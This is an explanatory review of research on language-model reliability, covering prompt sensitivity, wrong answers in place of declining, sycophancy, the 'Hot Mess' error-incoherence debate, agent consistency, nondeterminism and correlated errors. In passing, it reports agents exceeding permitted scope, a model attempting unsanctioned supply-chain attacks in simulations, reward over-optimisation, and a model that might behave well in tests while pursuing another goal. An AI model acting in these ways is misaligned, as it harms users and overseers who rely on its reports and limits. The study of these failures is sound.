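Zhou and colleagues' measure of difficulty concordance is highest when a model answers every question correctly up to some level of difficulty and fails every question above it. A user who can judge roughly how hard a question is would then know when to trust the answer. If accuracy falls gradually from 90% on the easiest questions to 10% on the hardest, difficulty still predicts errors on average, but users can't fully trust the answers at any level of difficulty.

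Accuracy fell as questions got harder, so a person's sense of difficulty was some guide to where a model would fail. But no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on easy questions.

Such uneven progress can make errors rarer but harder to foresee. Suppose an old model gets 90 of 100 easy questions and 10 of 100 hard ones right, while a new model gets 92 and 80 right. Total mistakes fall from 100 to 28, but someone who checks only the hard questions would catch 90% of the old model's mistakes and 71% of the new one's. Most people would still prefer the new model, so "less reliable" in the paper's title shouldn't be read as "more often wrong".

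In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) have since proposed general scales for explaining and predicting AI performance.

### Wrong answers in place of no answer

Avoidance fell sharply between the smallest GPT-3 model and text-davinci-003, rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The change was smaller in the LLaMA family. The researchers found only a few weak correlations between how hard a question was and how often a model declined to answer it. "They are answering almost everything these days," José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, told *Nature*, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all*.

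Zhou and colleagues measured this by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of wrong and avoided answers combined. Suppose a base model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong, while its tuned version answers 60 correctly, avoids 5 and gets 35 wrong. The share of wrong answers by this measure rises from 29% to 88%. If a user believes every answer, the tuned model misleads them 35 times instead of 20. But the error rate among the questions each model answers falls from 40% to 37%, so the tuned model's answers are slightly more trustworthy.

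Much of the lost avoidance was irrelevant text rather than caution. A base model that continues a sum with another exam question has avoided the task by this definition, although its output isn't a response to the sum's difficulty. When tuned models avoided a question, they were more likely to give a reply such as "I don't know". Zhou and colleagues count this as progress, but such replies were inconsistent and far too rare to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. The wrong answers therefore replaced irrelevant text more than they replaced refusals. They may still do more harm, because readers can easily see that irrelevant text isn't an answer.

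In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were correct and could say that they were unsure. Engadget reports that volunteers typically mistook 10% to 40% of wrong answers for correct ones. They did well only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams, which anyone can check by comparing letters. Few people know the answers to other questions, such as which city is the largest within 98 km of Altea. People also accepted many wrong answers to questions they could recognise as hard.

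Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers caused this by adding more difficult material to the training data and penalising answers that hedge. They suggest training models on people's expectations of difficulty, and giving models for fields such as medicine an explicit option to decline to answer.

### Fewer changes after rewording

A model that is usually right will usually be right under two different wordings, so a measure of stability has to separate consistency from accuracy. Zhou and colleagues use

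stability = ½ × [P(correct again | correct) + P(not correct again | not correct)]

where "again" means with another randomly chosen wording of the same question. They then rescale the result to run from 0 to 100. Suppose two models each give correct answers half the time. The first always gets the same half of the questions right, whatever the wording, and scores 100. The second gets every question right under half of the wordings and scores 0.

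Tuned models were more stable by this measure, and the most powerful tuned model in each family was the most stable. The GPT models improved a lot, but the LLaMA models improved less, and all of them remained highly sensitive to wording even on addition, where questions are hardly ambiguous. The largest GPT-3 base model and the LLaMA base models could do some easy tasks only with a suitable prompt, so tuning partly made existing abilities easier to use.

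Even the more stable models still varied with the wording of the prompt at some levels of difficulty. Some wordings reduced errors on hard questions but increased them on easy ones. A company that chooses a prompt by testing it on the most difficult cases could therefore make its chatbot worse at routine ones.

### Old models and unusual tasks

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), four academics commented on the study. Pablo Haya Coll noted that *Nature* had received it in June 2023 and published it more than a year later. He thought the conclusions probably also held for GPT-4o and Llama 3, which came out in the meantime and were built similarly. He expected o1 to be different, because OpenAI had trained it to reason at length before answering. When he gave an early version, o1-preview, the example prompts from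 the paper, it did much better on problems that GPT-4 had failed.

Andreas Kaltenbrunner objected that anagrams, long sums and geography questions are particularly difficult for language models and that few people use them for such things. Anagrams are harder for models because they receive text as tokens, not letters. The objection applies less to the transforms set, which imitates office work such as rescheduling an agenda. Both GPT and LLaMA models failed on some of the simplest items in that set too. Josep Curto noted that the participants were not experts. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted the same population to estimate difficulty for all five sets.

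Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also published informal checks on four later models: o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" when given the letters of "yummy". On some of the hardest tasks, the o1 models reasoned for 50 to over 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

These examples show that the problems still occurred, but not how often, since the researchers selected many of them to illustrate failures. They ran every model except Llama through its company's chat website, where they could not set the temperature to zero. So if o1-preview answered one wording correctly and another incorrectly, the difference might have been due to chance rather than the wording.

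The headline of AlphaGalileo's press release, *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, overstates the evidence. It fits the results on avoidance and on easy questions, but accuracy and stability under rewording both improved.

### Why a confident model can switch answers

Rewording a question changes the scores a model gives to possible answers. Suppose the only answers are A and B, each one token long. If A's score exceeds B's by a gap g, softmax gives A the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−g)). The table compares two models under four wordings of the same question. The second model's gaps are all ten times as large, so its output is more sharply peaked.

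| Wording | Gap in flatter model | Probability of A | Gap in peaked model | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 82% | 15 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 73% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 62% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 38% | −5 | 0.7% |

A user who tries the first three wordings on the peaked model will almost always see A and may reasonably consider the matter settled. With the fourth wording, the same user will almost always see B, however many times they repeat the question. The flatter model gives mixed answers under every wording, so the user can at least see that its answers are uncertain.

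At temperature zero, both models answer A, A, A and B. Sharpening the output probabilities alone therefore cannot make a model more stable in a test like Zhou and colleagues'. To do that, training has to move the gap further from zero without increasing the effect of wording by the same proportion. For example, adding 1 to each of the flatter model's gaps would raise the fourth to 0.5 and make all four answers A. The tuned models' higher stability must come from a change of this kind.

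A model's confidence can still help predict whether its answer will survive rewording. If rewording shifts the gaps for all questions by similar amounts, the answers with the widest gaps will rarely change. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correlation between a model's confidence and its stability across prompts.

### Formatting, word changes and paraphrases

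In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied only prompt features that should be irrelevant, such as separators, capital letters and spaces, and found that the accuracy of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters could differ by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. The sensitivity persisted in larger models and after instruction tuning. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a later study of paraphrases, with over 6.5 million test cases from 20 models and 39 tasks, in which rewording changed both the models' scores and their ranking.

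Studies disagree on whether larger models are more robust to rewording. The healthcare paper cites a study in which larger models were comparatively robust to equivalent prompts, and adding worked examples to the prompt also helped. But in research summarised in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, the standard deviation across prompts was slightly higher for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chat (0.156) than for the 7-billion-parameter version (0.133). The larger version scored 9.38% with its worst prompts and about 55% with its best.

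These results conflict less than they seem to. The larger Llama model also had a higher average score, and a model that does badly with every prompt has little room to vary. Comparing the best and worst prompts also emphasises rare failures, which hardly affect an average. So a larger model may be steadier for most users but still fail badly for a few. The healthcare paper adds that researchers often cannot predict which prompts will be worst.

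Leading models are still sensitive to small changes in prompts. In *Brittlebench* (2026), every model lost accuracy on altered prompts, most of all when the surface form changed. Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's most capable models when it was released in late 2025, lost about as much accuracy as open-weight models when the researchers altered words or added context, though it was fairly robust to padding. Paraphrases written by a language model reduced accuracy less than changes to surface form did. The researchers suggest that a language model may standardise the wording and so make the question easier, so this result may not mean that models cope well with human paraphrases.

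The same change can also help one model and hurt another. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that changing the forms of words in summarisation prompts improved the score of Command R+, a large model, by 23.6%, but lowered the scores of the smaller Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B by about 16%. A prompt refined on a small model may therefore need retesting on a large one.

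*Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) uses a stricter score called reliable@10, which requires a model to succeed on ten closely related versions of an instruction. On instructions about the number of words in a response, OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 96.0% by ordinary accuracy to 88.0% by reliable@10, while Qwen3-32B fell from 83.1% to 40.0%. On another type of instruction, Qwen fell from 69.2% to 12.0%. If success on each version of the word-count instructions were independent, the expected scores would be 0.96¹⁰, or 66%, for GPT-5 and 0.831¹⁰, or 16%, for Qwen. Both models did better, so their failures were concentrated in certain instructions. That makes the failures easier to foresee, provided someone has tested those instructions. The two models differ in much more than size, so the gap between them can't be attributed to scale.

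Rewording doesn't always have an effect. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested whether models put protecting a subject ahead of the consequences of a decision. Another model rewrote 285 prompts, and the researchers kept the 262 rewrites that two judges accepted as equivalent. None of the four models showed a statistically reliable change in how often it put protection first. However, this compares averages, in which opposite switches on individual questions would cancel out.

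Sensitivity to wording also complicates comparisons between base and tuned models. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked both kinds of model about the authorship of texts and scored the models on a scale where zero means guessing. Tuning changed the score by an average of 0.43, up or down, but switching between two wordings of the prompt changed the measured effect of tuning by 0.30. Tuning lowered the score under all three wordings in only 8 of 18 comparisons. A researcher who used a single prompt could easily have reached a different conclusion about what tuning does.

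### Errors without a warning

Even if users can't foresee a mistake, a drop in the model's confidence might reveal it. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) argues that this works less well in larger models. He compared the probability each model gave to a token with that given by a stronger model. Larger models began their responses with a smaller gap in knowledge, but the gap grew more as the response went on. After a fabrication, the model's entropy returned to normal within one token, while the risk of further error lasted up to 23 times longer. Semantic entropy triggered a warning about 30% less often in this confident state, although the state contained nearly four times as many fabrications.

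This is a preprint by a single author, and disagreement with a stronger model isn't always an error. The larger models also start better, which is an advantage, especially in short answers. But the result is a reason to check long responses to the end, since a correct and confident opening may be a poor guide to the rest.

### Prompts that mislead on purpose

A misleading prompt changes the wording and also pushes the model toward a wrong answer. An early study of Google's PaLM models, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), found that both larger size and instruction tuning made models more likely to repeat a user's stated opinion. This may be partly because such models are better at detecting the opinion in the prompt, which they must do before they can repeat it.

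*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) looked for the cause inside a model by inserting a wrong answer into multiple-choice prompts and measuring the influence of individual attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one token to another. Some heads in the base model already passed on the inserted answer. In the tuned version, the ten strongest of these had more than twice as much effect (0.116 compared with 0.051), while the heads that retrieve the model's own answer had hardly changed. Tuning had apparently made the user's claim more influential without weakening the model's knowledge.

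Large models also differ greatly from one another. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) found that leading models had similar, often perfect, scores for abstract reasoning. On resisting a user's false premise, Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B scored a perfect 1.00, while xAI's Grok 4 scored 0.25. Scores for consistency under rephrasing ranged from 0.50 to 1.00. These models are all large, so the differences probably come more from how each company trained its model than from size.

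Stability under ordinary rewording also gives little protection against someone looking for a failure. If one wording in a hundred makes a model give a wrong answer, a person who asks once has a 1% chance of getting one. Someone who tries 500 wordings at random has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of getting at least one.

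## Whether repeated attempts fail in the same way

When a language model gets a question wrong, a second attempt may produce the same mistake, a different mistake or the right answer. Testers can easily find a mistake that recurs every time, but asking again won't fix it. They may miss an intermittent mistake, though a user who asks several times may notice it. Larger models make fewer mistakes overall, but the ones they still make on hard questions are not clearly more consistent. Agents, systems that let a model act through tools such as a web browser, often complete a task on one run and fail it on the next.

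### Bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error recurs from one attempt to the next. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely the attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes on every attempt, and close to 1 if the mistakes nearly cancel out when the attempts are averaged. Statisticians usually measure bias and variance across many models trained from different random seeds, but Hägele and colleagues measured them across repeated attempts by one finished model.

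Four numbers can represent an answer to a question with options A to D, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If A is right, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). A model that picks A 70% of the time and each other option 10% of the time has an average answer of (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The squared bias is the squared distance between this average and the target, which is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1², or 0.12. The squared distance from the target is 2 for a wrong attempt and 0 for a right one. Since 30% of attempts are wrong, the average error is 0.3 × 2, or 0.6. The variance is the remaining 0.48, so the error-incoherence is 0.48 / 0.6, or 0.80.

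| Behaviour on one question | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Blind guessing among all four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Right 70% of the time, mistakes all on one option | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Right 70% of the time, mistakes spread evenly | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Right 90% of the time, mistakes spread evenly | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.93 |

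When a model improves from 70% to 90%, its variance falls from 0.48 to 0.19. Its error-incoherence still rises, because its squared bias falls proportionally more, from 0.12 to 0.013. A model's answers may therefore vary less even as its error-incoherence rises, and readers need the variance itself to tell whether they do. High error-incoherence also doesn't mean that a model behaves randomly, since blind guessing gives only 0.50.

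On a single question, error-incoherence depends mostly on how often the model is right, but it is more informative across many questions. Suppose a model always gets the same nine of ten questions right and always picks the same wrong option on the tenth. It is right 90% of the time with an error-incoherence of 0, and a user can learn which question to avoid. If the model instead had a 90% chance of getting each question right, its error-incoherence would be 0.93, and the user couldn't learn which questions to avoid.

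The paper's main results for multiple-choice questions use KL divergence instead of squared distance. Hägele and colleagues report that squared distance and a right-or-wrong score gave similar patterns.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent mistakes

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading reasoning models when the research took place in summer 2025, and the open Qwen3 family. Each model usually made at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks were of three kinds:

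- The multiple-choice tests were MMLU and a test of scientific reasoning called GPQA.
- In SWE-bench, agents fix faults in real software, and the researchers recorded which automatic checks each fix passed.
- Model-Written Evals asks about risky behaviour, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The researchers used it both with and without answer options.

On GPQA and MMLU, each attempt also used a different random set of worked examples, so some of the variance there comes from the prompt.

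Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long a model reasoned about them on average. Error-incoherence rose with the length of reasoning in every model and task, and with the number of actions in SWE-bench. Bias can't be measured on the open-ended safety questions because they have no single right answer, but the answers to these also differed more in meaning when the reasoning was longer. Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt at one question about being disconnected.

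Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the pattern. But more mistakes don't automatically raise error-incoherence, although a commenter on RobertM's critical LessWrong post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, thought the result trivially obvious because models make more mistakes on complex tasks. In the four-option example, error-incoherence falls from 0.93 at 90% accuracy to 0.80 at 70%. It rises with difficulty only if variance grows faster than squared bias.

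To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. A second LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, accepts the correlation but suggests that it arises because a short argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one could support any of them. The difference between the halves would then come from the questions rather than the models.

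In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly by raising the setting that lets a model reason for longer on GPQA. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. So attempts that happened to run long had less consistent mistakes, but allowing longer reasoning mostly made mistakes a little more consistent. This suggests that length alone isn't the cause. An attempt may run long because the model is already uncertain or on a wrong track. Hägele and colleagues explain the improvement by saying that a larger allowance gives the model room to detect an error and go back.

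### Mixed results on model size

Hägele and colleagues tested the effect of size with Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They divided the MMLU questions into equal groups by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a rough guide to difficulty. Accuracy rose with size, fastest on the hardest questions. Error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions, but stayed level or rose on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Squared bias fell at a similar rate in all groups, but variance fell much more slowly in the harder ones. As in the step from 70% to 90%, any rise in error-incoherence here came from bias falling faster than variance, not from the larger models' answers becoming more erratic.

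RobertM accuses the paper of selective emphasis because its abstract highlights the settings in which larger models were more incoherent. He reads most of the experiments as showing that error-incoherence stayed level or fell with size. In Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, it fell in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest group. David Johnston, who defended parts of the paper in the comments, thought the relationship between size and incoherence was unclear. Sonnet 4 was more consistent than o3-mini and o4-mini on some tasks and less consistent on others. Hägele and colleagues also call the relationship inconsistent in the current version of their blog post.

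The clearest rise came from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues wrote a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface by taking downhill steps of a fixed length. They then trained small networks, of the type used in language models, to predict the program's next step, with every position and step written in digits. When a trained network generated a whole descent, each step it predicted set the starting point for the next, so errors could build up, much as base models drift when they generate long texts.

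Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster with size than their variance did. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learnt the right goal faster than they learnt to take many steps in a row towards it. Smaller networks had lower error-incoherence partly because they stopped making progress at some point, which limited how far apart their attempts could end up.

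RobertM objected that the small networks' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a different goal, so the experiment is almost no evidence about whether a very capable model would pursue the wrong goal. Johnston replied that it is at least some evidence that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching it, and that the open question is how strong this evidence is.

### Averaging several attempts

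Combining several attempts reduces inconsistent mistakes. Hägele and colleagues had o4-mini attempt each GPQA question 320 times, then averaged the probabilities it gave to the answer options across groups of up to 32 attempts. Averaging E attempts divided the variance by E, as expected from theory, and left the bias unchanged.

In the example of a model that is right 70% of the time with evenly spread mistakes, averaging four attempts reduces the variance from 0.48 to 0.12, which equals the squared bias. The error falls from 0.60 to 0.24, and the error-incoherence falls to 0.50. With 32 attempts, the variance is 0.015 and the error-incoherence is 0.11. Further attempts would reduce the error very little, because nearly all of what remains is bias, which averaging does not reduce.

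Averaging repeated attempts works for answers but often not for actions. Once an agent has refunded the wrong customer, for example, averaging 31 more attempts won't undo the refund. Hägele and colleagues expect random errors to add up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them along the way.

### The hot mess theory and its critics

The paper's title comes from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the paper's co-authors. He doubted that an AI much more intelligent than people would pursue an unintended goal single-mindedly, as is commonly feared. People seem to be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, yet they change their goals and undermine their own plans. His "hot mess theory" is that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be.

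Sohl-Dickstein tested this by surveying 14 volunteers who had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five volunteers then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six ranked them by how well a single consistent set of goals explained their behaviour. Nobody did both rankings, and Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the volunteers his hypothesis. Within each category, the volunteers ranked the more intelligent entities as less coherent.

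The volunteers ranked intelligence similarly but coherence very differently, which suggests that they understood the word "coherence" in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and offered another explanation, that people may find it harder to work out what an intelligent creature is trying to do, so its purposeful behaviour looks muddled to them. A crow, for example, might be as coherent as a sea anemone. He also noted that a less coherent entity can still be more effective. If an agent's ability triples while the share it devotes to any consistent aim halves, it pursues that aim with 1.5 times as much ability as before.

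The 2026 paper measures something much narrower, and RobertM mainly objects that it used the same word. Its original version called the ratio simply "incoherence", which readers take to mean muddled or aimless behaviour. By this definition, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" although it hardly makes any errors, and a rock would be perfectly coherent because its behaviour never varies.

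One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of the criticism and would revise both texts. The researcher suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and listed two other meanings of coherence that the study had not measured: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt are consistent with each other. The second can differ completely from what the paper measured. For example, an agent might wrongly assume at the start of one run that a company's prices include tax, and make a hundred decisions that follow from this. On the next run it might wrongly assume that the prices are in dollars, and follow that through just as strictly. Each run would look purposeful, but the error-incoherence could be high.

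Hägele and colleagues now use the term "error-incoherence" in the paper, and they changed the blog post too. They replaced a claim that larger scale does not imply "supercoherence" with one about errors alone, and added a passage on the limits of their method. They call the link between error-incoherence and longer reasoning and more actions their most robust finding. In the paper, they still suggest that the failures of advanced AI will resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

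That forecast goes well beyond the experiments, which used tasks with a known right answer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards a badly chosen objective. The summariser that OpenAI trained too hard against a reward model is an example. RobertM adds that a model which deliberately behaved well in tests while pursuing another goal would look harmless by this measure.

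Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for expecting inconsistent errors. Only a vanishingly small share of systems that change step by step according to a rule steadily pursue a fixed goal, so they argue that a language model won't pursue one unless developers make a considerable effort. RobertM answers, with a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, that only a vanishingly small share of such systems produce grammatical English either, yet training produces models that do. Companies are also putting great effort into building agents that can work towards a goal for a long time.

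Johnston's more specific defence concerns some researchers' fear that a model will become very good at achieving goals before training has fixed the right goal. Such a model should fail consistently, because it would be able to achieve its goal and would gain nothing by varying its behaviour. If it instead picked a new goal at random each time, it would keep undoing its own work. Inconsistent failures in capable models would therefore be evidence against this fear, though Johnston was unsure how strong. Another commenter objected that random behaviour is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors.

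Another critical post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure, each with its own cause and fix.

### Agents on repeated runs

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. The agents were based on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 (such as GPT-4 Turbo) and 2026 (such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7). The 165 GAIA tasks require web browsing, work with files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where an agent talks to a customer and changes bookings or issues refunds. The paper used only 26 of the 50 τ-bench tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

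Each agent attempted every task five times. The outcome consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs.

| Successful runs out of five | Consistency score |
|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.04 |

Readers found a mistake in this calculation in an early version of the paper, and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it. In the corrected figures, consistency was low across all models, and the newest ones did not reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. For example, an agent with an 80% chance of success on each run will almost certainly succeed at least once in five runs, but has only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. A company that tests an agent only until it succeeds once therefore learns very little about how often it will work for customers.

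Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each run, but in a different order. The computing time and money they used also varied a lot between runs, especially on GAIA. Over the two years of releases, a combined reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. The score combines repeatability with how well agents cope with faults and changed prompts, and how well they judge their own chances of success.

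Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model knows more ways to solve a task, and so varies more between runs. However, the consistency formula gives a perfect 1 to an agent that fails every task, while an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task would average about 0.71. Some of the smaller models' consistency may therefore come from tasks that were too hard for them. Reasoning models were generally more reliable overall than models without reasoning, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

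The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one way of connecting the models to tools for each. Whether the scores are good enough depends on how the agent is used. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it acts alone.

Repeated runs also help testers catch rare but dangerous behaviour, which a single test can easily miss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. In a separate review of 122 evaluation runs with several models, AISI found that agents had gone beyond the permitted scope in 10 (8%). If a model had an 8% chance of doing this on each run, a tester would have only about a 35% chance of seeing it in five runs, and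 would need about 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero to rule out random sampling, except for reasoning models, which didn't allow this and ran at their default settings. Even a plain chatbot at temperature zero can give different answers to the same prompt, although in principle an agent at that setting should do exactly the same thing on every run if its surroundings don't change.

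The differences begin with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose it rounds each result to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and then 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

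Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the varying order of the additions to the way servers process requests from many users together in batches. The most efficient way to split up the sums depends on the size of the batch, so the rounding errors in one user's answer depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. Many engineers believed that the order varied because a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order. The paper rejects this explanation because the usual programs for running a language model give identical results when they process an identical set of requests.

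These tiny errors usually don't change which token scores highest. But when two tokens have almost the same score, an error can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different text. Thinking Machines asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged on his birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

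"Queens" and "New York" are both correct answers to where Richard Feynman was born, so counting different texts exaggerates how much the answers disagree. Small differences in wording can matter more for an agent. If it searches the web for "Feynman Queens" on one run and "Feynman New York" on another, it may find different pages and make different decisions afterwards. A model that concentrates more probability on its top token should have fewer near-ties between tokens, but even rare ties have many chances to occur in a long chain of reasoning.

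Engineers can remove this source of variation by making the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines did this, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42. The change guarantees the same output only for exactly the same input, so an extra space in the prompt could still change the result of a near-tie.

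## Whether different models are becoming alike

Chatbots from different companies often answer an open-ended request with the same main idea, and accurate models tend to choose the same wrong options on multiple-choice tests. The evidence for shared mistakes is stronger because researchers can calculate how often independent models would make the same mistake. Estimating how often independent writers would have the same idea is much harder.

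### One hundred open-ended requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 requests from real conversations with GPT-4, choosing ones with many acceptable answers. They gave 100 of these requests to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1. The researchers used an embedding model to measure how similar the answers were, on a scale where identical texts score 1 and answers to unrelated requests score about 0.1 to 0.2.

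When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page.

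Jiang and colleagues also pooled the 25 models' answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar answers. On average, these came from about eight models. The 25 models were the strongest or largest in their families, so the comparison can't show whether large models are more alike than small ones.

### How similar are two different ideas?

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, using answers from 43 of the original study's models. Pairs of answers with different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because both answers are short texts on the same topic. An average of 0.75 between two models is therefore only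 slightly higher than the similarity between answers with different ideas.

Some excess similarity remains. Even with a sampling method intended to increase variety, 61% of the original study's pairs had similarity scores above 0.8, compared with 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas. But the 61% comes from repeated answers by the same model, so it is better evidence that individual models repeat themselves than that different models are becoming alike.

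Jiang and colleagues reported that metaphors about time formed two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors, a river appeared in 90% of the 43 models' answers and weaving in only 3%. A river also appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers from 15 newer models. The weaving group was therefore much less important than the original graph suggested, but the preference for rivers was very strong.

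Time was also one of the least varied of 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reproducing a human habit. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that language models had written most of them. An earlier study by Wenger and Kenett compared answers from models and people on creative tasks, and found that the models' answers were much more similar to one another than the people's were.

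### When raters disagree

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people rating each answer or pair of answers. The raters often disagreed about which answer was better. Scores from reward models and from language models used as judges matched the average human rating less closely when the raters disagreed or found the answers about equally good.

This could contribute to convergence, because tuning magnifies small errors in reward, and companies with similar reward models may favour the same one of two equally good answers. But some of the drop in correlation is unavoidable, because random noise has more effect when answers are of similar quality, even if the reward model is good.

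### Measuring shared mistakes

Raw agreement on a test is a poor measure of similarity because it rises with accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, their errors are independent, and each spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. Both are right on 64% of the questions (0.8 × 0.8). Both are wrong on 4%, and they choose the same wrong option on a third of those. They therefore agree on about 65% by chance. Two models with 95% accuracy would agree on about 90%.

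Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, dealt with this by looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. According to the regression for the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies agree on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. If each is one standard deviation more accurate, they agree on about 74%. On the second leaderboard, the corresponding rise is only from 40% to about 45%.

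Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models with 80% accuracy agree on 80% of the questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that are almost evenly split between A and B count as similar even if their top answers differ.

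Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. On two sets of difficult questions, more accurate models were more similar to each other, and this trend was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions.

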